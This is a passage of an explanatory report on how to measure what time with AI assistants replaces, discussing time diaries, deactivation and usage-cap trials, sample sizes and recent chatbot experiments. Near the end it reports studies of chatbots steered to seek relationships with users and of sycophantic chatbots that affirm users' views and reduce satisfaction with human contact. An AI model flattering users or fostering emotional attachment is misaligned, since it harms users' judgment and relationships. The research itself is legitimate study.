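The extract also shows why the second column matters for displacement. If she lost the chatbot, she might plan her holiday with a travel website during the same programme. Her main activities would stay the same, even though a website had replaced the AI.

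### What official surveys record

No federal survey connects people's use of AI to a detailed record of their activities, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics proposal quoted in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026). The bureau wants to add questions about AI to the American Time Use Survey for two years, starting in January 2027. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) invited comments on the proposal until September 8, and FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reported in July that the plan still needed clearance from the Office of Management and Budget.

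The questions would accompany the diary and ask whether people have used AI tools and for which tasks. Researchers could then compare the days of users and non-users across the whole country for the first time. However, the stated aims don't include counting minutes of AI use, and the comparison would again have the Sunday-school problem.

European diaries come closer to recording AI use. According to Eurostat, the 2018 guidelines for its members' surveys added a column for recording whether the person used a computer, smart device, the internet or something similar during each activity. The woman in the extract could tick it four times for AI, but she would tick it in the same way for an online recipe or a streamed film.

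Japan planned to collect diaries from about 183,000 people aged 10 and over in October 2026. The Statistics Bureau of Japan's draft outline, *令和８年社会生活基本調査の概要（案）及び前回調査からの主な変更点*, lists the main changes from the previous survey, which include a new item on watching sport away from the venue but nothing on AI.

General household surveys have been quicker to add questions about AI, but their measures are cruder. The ITU experts compared AI questions from nine surveys by national and international bodies. Most of the surveys asked whether people had used AI tools in some recent period, and only two asked separately how often. None of the questions the experts list covers how long people used the tools.

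### Sixteen minutes a day

The best-known figures for minutes of AI use therefore come from market research. EMARKETER's *AI fuels more desktop use while TV keeps its sports advantage* (2026) puts the 2026 average at 16 minutes a day per American adult and 32 minutes per active user. By these figures, about half of adults are active users, close to Pew Research Center's estimate of the share who use chatbots. The figures are forecasts made for advertisers. EMARKETER's *Generative AI is the fastest-growing screen time activity* explains that they cover "native" chatbots and platforms, which suggests they leave out much of the AI inside search and office software.

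EMARKETER also forecasts that total media time will reach 13 hours and 26 minutes a day, and says that generative AI added a new block of screen time "without reducing usage in other media categories". AI may still have displaced other uses of time.

Media totals commonly count simultaneous activities twice, so an hour of watching television while using a phone becomes two hours of media. EMARKETER does not explain its counting rule in either article, but its total is hard to fit into a day without a lot of overlap. In the diaries Wallsten used, sleep and other personal care, work and household activities took up 883 minutes of an average day. Adding EMARKETER's 806 minutes of media gives 1,689 minutes, about four hours more than a day. Some of the overlap must be between media and other activities, such as listening to the radio while driving, and some is probably between one screen and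 another. EMARKETER tells advertisers to assume that people watching television are also looking at a second or third screen.

Suppose a couple watch television for two hours every evening and talk for 16 minutes of it. One of them then starts using a chatbot during those 16 minutes instead. That person's television time stays the same, and a media total that counts both screens rises from 120 to 136 minutes. The total doesn't show that the chatbot replaced conversation, because it only counts time spent on media.

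Careful counting wouldn't fix this entirely. If someone stays up 16 minutes later to use a chatbot, their media time rises by 16 minutes with no double counting, but they lose sleep. Time spent on other media can also grow for reasons unrelated to AI. EMARKETER credits live sport with slowing the decline of traditional television, so television might have gained time if AI had not existed.

National averages from a proper time diary have no double counting, but they may not soon show what AI use replaces. Coyle and colleagues note that the time spent on most detailed activities in the American survey changed by only about five minutes over two decades. If 16 minutes of daily AI use came evenly from eight activities, each would lose two minutes a day, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary drift.

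### Which instruments to combine

The assistant's own telemetry is the best starting point for measuring minutes of AI use, with the user's consent and a stated rule for when a session ends. Phone and computer logs should supplement it, because someone who loses access to one assistant may open another. The best instrument for the rest of the day is a diary like the invented one above, with columns for a second activity and for who else was present, kept on several days, including a weekend.

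Researchers need to be careful when combining telemetry with a time diary. If telemetry shows 15 minutes of assistant use between 20:30 and 21:50, but the diary shows that television was on throughout, they shouldn't subtract 15 minutes from television. Telemetry is better for measuring how long the use lasted, and the diary is better for showing whether it was the main activity. Researchers should leave secondary activities, which are recorded in the diary's second column, out of the time budget and analyse them separately.

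In a randomized trial, both groups should fill in the same diary on the same days. Random errors in the diary then make the result less precise but don't bias the comparison. But participants who have just given up AI may pay more attention to their conversations and report more of them, which would look like a real increase. Logs of calls and messages can provide a partial check. Researchers can also use experience sampling, asking participants at random moments whether they are with anyone, before they have had time to form an overall impression of their week.

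Some of what an assistant replaces will still be too brief for people to record in a diary. A two-minute question to a colleague is as easy to forget as one to a chatbot, so a short end-of-day survey should also ask how many times the person asked someone for help, and whom they asked.

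## What can be learned by taking a product away or limiting it?

A diary and a usage log together can show how someone spent a day with a product, but not how they would have spent it without the product. Researchers can estimate this with a deactivation experiment, in which they pay randomly chosen users to give up the product for a set period. They can also cap its use. Most of these trials so far have involved social media and smartphones, and only a few recent ones have involved AI assistants.

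### Paying people to stop

The largest deactivation experiment took place before the 2020 American presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes parallel trials of the two products, which academics ran with researchers from Meta, the company that owns both. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

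For the Facebook trial, Meta put an invitation at the top of 10.6 million users' news feeds. About 673,000 clicked on it, and 43,249 agreed to take part and completed an enrolment survey. The final sample was 19,857 people who used Facebook for at least 15 minutes a day, or about one in 530 of those invited. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users in race, party, education and use of the platform, but people who accept such invitations may be unusual in other ways.

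People who clicked were asked what weekly payment they would accept for leaving Facebook, and only those willing to do it for $25 a week could continue. The results therefore describe only people who would leave for that amount. A similar trial of an AI assistant would exclude many people whose jobs depend on the assistant, unless the payment were much higher.

The prices people name also indicate how much they value a product, although they may exaggerate to get more money. Researchers can discourage this by drawing the payment at random after people have named the minimum they would accept, and enrolling only those whose minimum is below the payment. Naming a higher minimum then can't raise the payment, but it can make someone miss a payment they would have accepted.

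The researchers paid a randomly selected 27% of participants $150 to stay off Facebook for six weeks. They paid the other 73%, the control group, $25 to stay off for only the first week.

The control group also stops briefly so that both groups have nearly the same experience at the start. Everyone deactivates an account and thinks they are in a study about giving up Facebook, so the two groups are less likely to answer surveys differently just because of what they believe about the study. People who dislike the idea of stopping also have a reason to drop out of either group. In a shorter trial, the control group can stop for a single day. However, the comparison covers only the extra weeks. If one week away permanently changed people's habits, both groups would change and comparing them would not reveal it.

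Meta deactivated the accounts itself and could see who logged back in. Those participants lost their payment, but the researchers still asked them to complete the remaining surveys. Before and after the trial, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. The researchers also offered to pay participants for permission to track their phone use, and obtained usable records for 29% of the Facebook sample and 25% of the Instagram sample. They surveyed participants again in December.

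### Limiting use

A study that caps usage follows similar steps. Researchers record everyone's normal use for a few weeks, randomly assign some people a limit, and record what both groups do while it applies. They then lift the limit and keep recording to see whether use returns to its old level.

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave a random group of participants a tool for setting their own daily time limits on each of their phone's apps. The limits were hard to dismiss because someone who reached one had to wait after asking for more time, and a change to a limit took effect only the next day.

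Researchers can also pay people to use a product less, as Goodman and colleagues did with Facebook. They set each person's baseline at their heaviest recent week of use, rounded up to the next quarter of an hour, so that people would start earning as soon as they cut back. The researchers also paid the control group $15 to $25 a week for its data, which gave both groups a reason to stay in the study.

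The control group's Facebook use then rose by about 10 minutes a day, perhaps partly because participants could now see their usage on a dashboard. Comparing the paid users only with their own earlier use would have missed this rise and underestimated the effect of the payments.

### From an offer to an estimate

Researchers usually can't force people to use a product less, but they can randomize who gets a nudge or an offer to do so. A trial that does this is called an encouragement design.

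Suppose a company offers a cap to a random half of its users. Average AI use in that half falls by 12 minutes a day relative to the other half, and socializing rises by 3 minutes. These are intention-to-treat effects, meaning average differences between the assigned groups, whether or not people complied. Dividing one by the other gives the diversion ratio for socializing:

$$\frac{E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]}{E[A \mid Z=0] - E[A \mid Z=1]} = \frac{3}{12} = 0.25,$$

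where $Z$ is 1 for people who got the offer and 0 for everyone else, $Y$ is minutes of socializing and $A$ is minutes of AI use. Goodman and colleagues calculated their diversion ratios this way, using the offer of payment as an instrumental variable, a factor that changes use but affects the outcome only through use.

The estimate applies only to people who changed their use because of the cap. Suppose half of those offered the cap accepted it, cut their use by 24 minutes and socialized for 6 minutes more, while the rest ignored it. The averages would still be 12 and 3, but the 0.25 would not describe the people who ignored the offer, who might be the heaviest users. Comparing only the people who kept to the cap with the control group would be the wrong way to solve this problem, because people may find it easier to keep to a cap in a week when they have plans with friends. Their extra socializing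 would then look like an effect of the cap.

The 0.25 is also correct only if the offer had its effect solely by reducing use of the assistant. If the message about the cap reminded people to call a friend, and this accounted for 1 of the 3 extra minutes, the true ratio would be 2/12, or about 0.17. Payments can cause the same problem, since someone who earns $150 may spend it on dinner with friends. A third group that gets the same message and money but no cap would show how large these side effects are.

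Deactivation trials need the same correction because some participants lapse. Allcott and colleagues divided the difference between the Facebook groups by about 0.87 to estimate the effect of staying off completely among people whom the $150 persuaded to stop.

### Where the time went

The table compares the payment trials by Goodman and colleagues with the deactivation trials by Allcott and colleagues. Both teams logged phone use.

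| Product | Method | Minutes removed per day | To other apps | Off the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Payment per hour saved | 56 | 61% | 39% |
| Instagram | Payment per hour saved | 35 | 71% | 29% |
| Facebook | Deactivation | 37 | About 75% | About 25% |
| Instagram | Deactivation | 20 | About 100% | About 0% |

In all four trials, the best estimate is that most of the freed time stayed on the phone. The differences between methods may be due to chance. In the payment trials, the 95% confidence interval for the share that moved off the phone is 21% to 58% for Facebook and about zero to 59% for Instagram.

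Trials that rely on self-reports tend to find a greater shift toward socializing. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Participants reported spending more time watching television alone and more time socializing with friends and family. Allcott and colleagues note that this earlier trial found a larger shift to offline activities than the phone logs showed in 2020. Self-reports may exaggerate the shift, although the logs count time on a laptop as time off the phone.

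Hall, Johnson and Ross tried to get a fuller account with diaries. They randomly assigned 135 people to give up social media for one, two, three or four weeks, or not at all. Every evening for 28 days, participants reported how they had spent four 4-hour blocks of the day. According to *Study reveals how we spend our time during a social media fast* (University of Kansas, 2018), people who gave up social media browsed the web more and did things they may have been putting off, such as work and housecleaning. Some lapsed, though. Discussing a companion paper, Warren, who edits a research digest for the British Psychological Society, points out that the researchers couldn't tell whether participants were scrolling without posting.

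Blocking software makes lapses harder. Aridor used it to restrict Instagram or YouTube, but with 366 students the estimates for individual activities were noisy. *Demand for Digital Attention* (Aridor, 2021), an early version of the work, reports that people who lost YouTube spent more time on apps they had installed during the block. A block can therefore lead people to products they weren't using before, and a list of products drawn up at the start of the trial would miss these.

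A wider block removes more of these alternatives. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones* (2025), Castelo and colleagues cut off mobile internet on people's phones for two weeks but left calls, texts and computers available. Participants reported spending more time socializing in person, exercising and being in nature. Their mental health and sustained attention also improved, and the researchers attribute part of the improvement to how people used the time. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect, because the trial randomized the block but participants chose how to spend their time.

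Researchers can randomize the replacement activity too. *Engaging in physical activity instead of (over)using the smartphone* compared cutting phone use by an hour a day for two weeks with adding half an hour of exercise a day, and with doing both. Cutting phone use improved mental health more than exercise did. Adding exercise to the phone reduction made little difference in the longer term, although it seemed to ease the craving at the start.

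### How many people does a trial need?

In the 2020 election study, deactivating Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD, which was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many outcomes. The Instagram group spent no more time off their phones, as far as the logs show, so extra offline time probably doesn't explain the improvement. The researchers think it more likely came from differences between Instagram and the apps people used instead.

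Smaller trials have often found no effect. The four-week diary study found no overall effect of abstinence on well-being or loneliness. PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* describes a review that pooled trials lasting from one day to nearly a month. The review found no significant average effect on positive emotions, negative emotions or life satisfaction, and no relationship between these effects and the length of the break.

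These results may not conflict with the 2020 study, because small trials can't reliably detect effects as small as 0.06 SD. A standard formula gives the number of people a trial needs:

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in each of two equal groups, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and $\delta$ is the smallest average difference between the groups that the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5% when there is no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size $\delta$.

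A trial needs about 4,360 people per group to detect an effect of 0.06 SD. The diary study's well-being analysis had 130 people in five groups, or about 26 per group. By the same formula, a comparison of two groups that size could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.78 SD or more. Daily diaries reduce this problem by measuring each person many times, but not enough to make up for a gap that large.

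The formula also works in minutes. If daily socializing has a standard deviation of 40 minutes, as in the earlier example for conversation, detecting a 3-minute increase takes 2,788 people per group, or about 3,100 if a tenth of them will drop out. Because $\delta$ is the intention-to-treat effect, offers that fewer people accept require larger samples. A cap that everyone accepted might raise socializing by 6 minutes, which would take 697 people per group to detect. If half of them ignore the cap, the average effect halves to 3 minutes and the required number quadruples.

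Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by measuring the outcome before the trial and adjusting for it. If people's socializing before the trial correlates at 0.6 with socializing during it, the adjustment cuts the required sample by 36%.

### Habits and self-control

Someone who scrolls for an hour may have wanted to, or may have meant to stop after ten minutes. *Digital Addiction* tried to measure how much use goes beyond what people intend, in a 2020 experiment covering Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. According to the Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026), the 1,933 participants went through a series of three-week periods, and during one of these some participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use.

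Their use stayed lower after the payments ended. This is evidence of habit formation, meaning that using a product less now leads people to use it less later.

The researchers used self-set limits to test for self-control problems. Someone who always used their phone as much as they had planned would gain nothing from a limit, but people who could set limits used their phones substantially less. The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The drop in phone use is more direct evidence than this estimate, which depends on the model's assumptions because nobody observed the same people without self-control problems.

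Participants also said they were less likely to lose sleep because of their phones or to use them to procrastinate, according to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real*. They knew the study was about phone use, so their reports are weaker evidence than the logs.

We can't infer a comparable percentage for AI assistants from this work, but the same test would be informative because it identifies minutes that users would like to have back. A forced cap can't isolate those minutes, because it also removes minutes they are glad to have spent.

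### The last minutes and the whole habit

When people's time with an assistant is capped, they usually give up the minutes they value least. A cap therefore measures what those minutes replace, while taking the assistant away entirely measures what all their use replaces.

Suppose someone uses an assistant for 30 minutes a day. A 20-minute cap removes 10 minutes of late-night chat and adds 4 minutes of sleep, a diversion ratio of 0.40. Removing the other 20 minutes, mostly daytime questions, adds only 2 more minutes of sleep. Deactivation would therefore add 6 minutes of sleep for 30 minutes removed, a ratio of 0.20. Both ratios are correct, but the one from the cap is more relevant to a company considering a late-night reminder. Randomly assigning different caps would show how the ratio changes as use falls.

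Partial limits can also affect well-being differently from total bans. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial that randomly assigned people to give up their smartphones for a week, use them an hour less each day, or carry on as usual. Both restrictions raised life satisfaction and reduced depression and anxiety, but four months later the benefits were larger and more stable among those who had only cut back. Participants estimated their own phone use, so it isn't clear how much either group reduced it.

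Paying people for each hour they cut can fall between these designs. Goodman and colleagues paid for marginal reductions in Facebook use, but people gave up most of their use, so the study's diversion ratios cover much more than the last few minutes of use.

### Substitution evidence in court

Substitution was also at issue in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, which the US District Court for the District of Columbia decided in November 2025. The Commission argued that Meta had a monopoly in the market for apps for keeping up with friends, which it said consisted of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and the much smaller MeWe. Meta argued that it also competed with TikTok and YouTube.

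Because the apps are free, few people replace one with another entirely, so the court mainly asked whether people would spend less time on Meta's apps if they became worse. It called the experiment by Goodman and colleagues the "single best evidence" of what consumers consider alternatives to Meta's apps.

People tend to spend spare time on what they already do a lot. To allow for this, the economist John List, who ran the experiment, divided each app's share of the diverted time by its share of people's earlier phone time. A result above 1 means people turned to the app more than their usual habits would predict. For users paid to cut back on Facebook, the results were 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat.

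Games gained more time from Facebook than any other type of app, but only slightly more than their usual share of phone time would predict. By the figures Goodman and colleagues report, games took about 24% of the time that moved to other apps and already made up about 21% of phone time outside Facebook, so the adjusted ratio is only about 1.1.

The court also considered outages and India's ban on TikTok, and concluded that TikTok and YouTube belonged in Meta's market and that Meta had no monopoly. It acknowledged that none of the evidence measured the effect of a small, lasting price increase, which is the usual legal test. The commission objected that if a monopolist has already made its product worse, users will seem readier to leave than they would be in a competitive market. The court replied that this wouldn't change which apps were the closest substitutes.

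A study of displacement has to cover more than the case did. It mattered little in the case whether people who put down their phones slept or watched television, but an AI company would need to know.

### Expectations, dropouts, rivals and other people

Participants in these trials know what they have given up, and someone who believes that social media is harmful may report feeling better because they expect to. Giving the control group a brief break helps reduce this bias, and so does neutral recruitment, such as Goodman and colleagues' advertisements, which didn't mention Facebook, Instagram or cutting back. Researchers can also ask people beforehand what effect they expect, and check whether the results depend on their answers.

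If heavy users drop out when they lose the product, the remaining participants will no longer be comparable with the control group. Paying both groups and surveying people who lapse reduces this problem. If the groups still finish at different rates, researchers can calculate how much the difference could matter. For example, if 90% of one group and 88% of the other complete the final survey, researchers can estimate the effect once without the happiest 2.2% of finishers in the first group, and again without the least happy 2.2%. For people who would finish in either group, the true effect should lie between the two results, provided that losing the product doesn't make some people drop out while keeping others in. The Facebook trial by Allcott and colleagues had a gap of about this size, and the improvement in emotional state stayed above zero across the whole range.

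If users who lose ChatGPT switch to Gemini, the trial estimates the effect of losing one company's assistant and provides little evidence about the effect of AI. Researchers can address this by restricting every assistant the participant uses, or at least by recording use of the others on all of the participant's devices. Goodman and colleagues based their payments on Meta's own records for a similar reason, since participants could otherwise have earned money by moving from their phone to a laptop.

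Taking a product from one person can also affect other people. A worker without an assistant may ask a colleague more questions, and if that colleague is in the control group, both groups' days will change and the comparison will be biased. Banning a product for everyone may have different effects from banning it for one person. Goodman and colleagues cite research finding that the value people placed on alternative social apps rose more when everyone was to lose TikTok than when only one person was.

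Researchers can deal with this by assigning whole offices or households to the same condition, and by surveying participants' friends and colleagues. Assigning groups requires more people because members of a group resemble each other. The required sample grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of people per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between members' outcomes. With offices of 10 people and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, so detecting a 3-minute difference in socializing requires about 4,040 people in each condition instead of 2,788.

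## What have experiments with AI assistants found?

Zhao and colleagues ran the closest AI equivalent of the social media deactivation trials. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and compared the two groups' social lives. Most other trials have asked people to use a chatbot and varied how it behaved, which makes them good evidence about how to design a chatbot but much weaker evidence about what time with one replaces.

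### Two weeks without AI

To take part, people had to use ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, have an account at least a month old, and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Of these participants, 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. So the trial mainly tested whether practical use of AI affects people's social lives, not whether AI companionship does.

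Participants installed a Chrome extension that blocked 36 AI services. It also checked their ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including any sent from a phone. Both groups completed one survey beforehand and four more over the two weeks. They also completed eleven short daily surveys about how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socializing and working.

The table gives the main effects of going two weeks without AI, compared with one day. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if giving up AI had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

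| Outcome | Effect (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Number of social interactions, daily surveys | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socializing, daily surveys | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working, daily surveys | −0.05 | 0.576 |
| Loneliness, two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | 0.016 |

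Participants' emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly.

The average increase in socializing time was not statistically significant, but the gap between the groups widened by about 0.024 SD a day, or roughly 0.3 SD over the two weeks, and this trend was highly significant. People may need several days to arrange to see someone, in which case the two-week average understates the effect of a longer break. Alternatively, people who had given up AI may have paid more attention to their social lives as the trial went on, and so reported more socializing.

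The result for working time is also uncertain. If assistants save people time at work, losing one should lengthen the working day. There was no sign of this, but the estimate is imprecise. If daily working time has a standard deviation of four hours, the 95% confidence interval extends to about 27 extra minutes of work a day, which is longer than many people spend with an assistant. Participants might also have worked the same hours without an assistant but got less done.

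We can't calculate diversion ratios from the trial because Zhao and colleagues reported changes in time in standard deviations and asked about only two activities. We therefore can't tell how much of the time people had spent with AI went to sleep, television or web search.

### Could something else explain the result?

The trial was small for the effect it found. Zhao and colleagues chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 SD. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 1,570 people in each to detect 0.1 SD reliably, by the formula in the previous section, and this trial had just over 300. Surveying everyone several times made the estimate more precise than the formula implies, but the 95% confidence interval still runs from about −0.19 to −0.01.

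With that much uncertainty, an estimate had to be about 0.09 SD or more to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, a trial like this would usually find no significant effect, and any significant estimate would be too large. The real effect on loneliness could therefore easily be half the reported one.

Dropout is a more serious problem. About 14% of the people assigned to two weeks without AI did not complete the final survey, compared with 26% of the control group. We might expect the opposite if giving up AI were hard, but money may explain the difference. People in the two-week group earned an $80 bonus if they complied, while the control group's bonus was $5.71.

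The analysis compares each person's later answers with their answers at the start, so losing people who were already less lonely would not by itself bias it, but losing people whose lives were changing might. For example, if some members of the control group quit because their week had filled up with plans, their improvement would go unrecorded. The control group would then look lonelier than it was, and giving up AI would seem more helpful.

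The trimming method from the previous section shows how much dropout could matter. It would remove 13.5% of the finishers in the two-week group, taking the loneliest in one calculation and the least lonely in another. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, each calculation moves the group's average by about 0.25 SD. Even if starting and final loneliness correlated at 0.8 and the researchers adjusted for starting loneliness, the average would still move by about 0.15 SD, enough to cancel an effect of 0.10 SD. This is a worst case and probably far from the truth, but the result does depend on assumptions about why people left.

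Zhao and colleagues checked these assumptions by giving more weight to finishers who resembled the people who had dropped out. The estimates were similar in size and direction, and they were also similar without adjustments for age and other demographic characteristics. Reweighting is a reasonable check, but it can only correct for characteristics the researchers recorded, and they did not record whether a participant's week had filled up with plans.

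The weighted analysis also compares the groups at the end of the trial, which is closer to the researchers' stated plan. For their main results, they switched to a model that uses all the surveys. The switch is easy to justify because it uses more of the data, but they chose it after stating their plan.

All the social outcomes were self-reported, and participants knew how long they had given up AI for, so their expectations may have affected their answers. If they had been inclined to report benefits of every kind, they should also have reported a better emotional state, but they didn't. A general wish to please the researchers therefore probably doesn't explain the results, although a specific belief about AI and loneliness still could.

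As far as the researchers could tell, 81% of those in the two-week group who completed the final survey fully complied with the instruction to stay away from AI. The extension could detect ChatGPT messages from any device, but not Gemini or Claude conversations on a phone, so for those the researchers relied on participants' own reports. Undetected use would probably make the effects look smaller than those of a complete break.

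The follow-up two weeks later, which reached 442 people (71% of the original sample), is encouraging but hard to interpret. People who had given up AI for two weeks reported less loneliness, a greater sense of competence and autonomy, and less AI use than the control group. But usage records shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference in ChatGPT use between the groups. If the people who gave up AI had returned to their normal use, something other than the absence of AI must have kept their loneliness down, perhaps continued contact with people they had started seeing again during the trial. The estimated effect was larger at follow-up (−0.16 SD), but its confidence interval overlaps heavily with that of the earlier estimate, so this is not good evidence that the effect grew.

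OpenAI funded participants' compensation through a research grant. Zhao and colleagues say they chose to study ChatGPT before receiving the money and that OpenAI had no role in the research. There is little reason to think the funding influenced the result, since a company would not usually hope for it.

I think the trial is decent evidence that practical AI use reduces contact with other people, but weak evidence about how much.

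### Lost requests for help

An assistant could reduce contact with other people by taking up time, or by answering questions people would otherwise ask each other. Zhao and colleagues looked for signs of both in what the two-week group wrote about their social lives at the end of the trial. About 42% described an improvement, another 42% little or no change, and 9% a worse or mixed experience.

Some of the improvements concerned time and attention. About 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, and a similar share said they had felt more present in conversations. Nearly 8% said they had turned to other people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues.

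If everyone who finished answered the question, 8% is only about 20 people. But the question asked about social interactions in general, and someone who had asked a colleague where to find a file might not have thought it worth mentioning. The analysis also left out the control group's answers, so we don't know how many people would have described similar changes after an ordinary two weeks.

Differences between users also suggest that functional displacement is the better explanation. When people gave up AI, loneliness fell more among those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, while the amount of time they usually spent with it each day made no difference. If assistants displaced social contact mainly by using up minutes, loneliness should have fallen most among the heaviest daily users. Over a year or two, someone may get used to asking the assistant first, even if each question takes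 only a minute.

Other explanations are possible. Participants estimated their own daily use, and errors in those estimates could hide a real relationship. An account's age is probably easier to report accurately. People also chose when to open their accounts, so those who did so in 2023 may differ from later adopters in ways that affect how they respond to losing AI.

Zhao and colleagues also found that people who were socializing more and enjoying it more after one week tended to be less lonely at the end. This is what we would expect if social contact caused the fall in loneliness, but people may also go out more because they feel less lonely.

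### Giving people a chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice.

According to the revised abstract, none of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it. Regardless of their assigned group, people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, socialized less and were more dependent on it than lighter users, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels.

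The trial was randomized, but it did not randomize how long people talked, so this comparison does not show that heavy use makes people lonely. It has the same weakness as the Pittsburgh study of heavier and lighter internet users. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint post by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, describes the links with extended daily use as correlations that are not causal.

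The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported, among other differences, that people who used either voice were less lonely at the end than people who used text, when the researchers held daily use constant. Holding use constant is risky because the assignment affected it. People used the text version for an average of 4.4 minutes a day and the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes. Someone who spends six minutes a day on the text version is keener than most of their group, while someone who spends six minutes with the expressive voice is typical of theirs. Comparing these two people brings back the differences that random assignment was supposed to remove.

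The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the month across the groups, but the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain the declines.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, an AI companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships.

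With fewer than 80 people in each group, this comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 SD or more. It would almost certainly have missed an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

The word games also limit what we can learn from the trial about displacement. They are a sensible way to isolate the effect of talking to a companion, because both groups spent ten minutes a day typing on a screen. But if those ten minutes replaced time with other people, such as a phone call to a parent, they did so in both groups, and the loss would cancel out in the comparison even with thousands of participants.

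After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger desire for company, support or someone to talk to than the word-game group. By the end of the third week, the difference had disappeared. A stronger desire for company could lead someone to call a friend or to open the app again, and we can't tell which from the trial. Few people seem to have become attached to the app. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group said they had kept using it, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing the games.

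Guingrich and Graziano found larger differences within the Replika group. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also thought it had affected their relationships more, generally for the better. But the researchers didn't assign people to see the chatbot this way, just as participants in the ChatGPT trial weren't assigned an amount of time to spend with it. People who enjoyed the conversations may have been more inclined both to see a mind in Replika and to credit it with improving their lives.

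### Warmer and more flattering chatbots

Developers can change how a chatbot behaves, though they can't randomize how human a user thinks it is. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed the behaviour of an open model, Llama 3.1, with a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity to make a particular behaviour stronger or weaker. Adding the vector made the model express more emotion, disclose more about "itself" and show more interest in a bond with the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal.

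Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or political issues, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging at first, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but the advantage had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Over the month, these versions made people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship. Both effects were greatest at a moderate level of relationship-seeking. These versions had no noticeable effect on people's emotional or social health.

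Kirk and colleagues suggest that displacement may describe the risk better than addiction, because people might come to want a chatbot that does them no good and spend less time on healthier activities. The trial supports only part of this argument. It shows that warmth can increase the wish for more AI companionship, but everyone had the same schedule of short conversations, and the researchers did not measure what people gave up for them. People who say they want AI companionship in the future may also never spend much time on it.

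The topic of conversation had a small effect. After a month, people who had discussed personal matters had worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics, by 0.06 SD. To see whether the personal conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who had talked to the model only once. The politics group did better than these people, and the personal group did about the same.

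The researchers interpret this as an opportunity cost, meaning that the personal conversations were not harmful but replaced something better, a political discussion with the same chatbot. The result therefore doesn't show how the personal conversations compare with an evening with a friend. The comparison with the separate study is weaker evidence than the rest because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

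Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied flattery instead of warmth in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They define a sycophantic chatbot as one that actively affirms the user's views and reasoning. In their longest trial, they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it twelve times over three weeks.

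The sycophantic chatbot left people less satisfied with their interactions with other people than the neutral one did (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). It also reduced by 0.37 points the gap between how inclined they were to seek advice from friends and family and how inclined they were to seek it from the chatbot. But it did not change how much time they spent with others.

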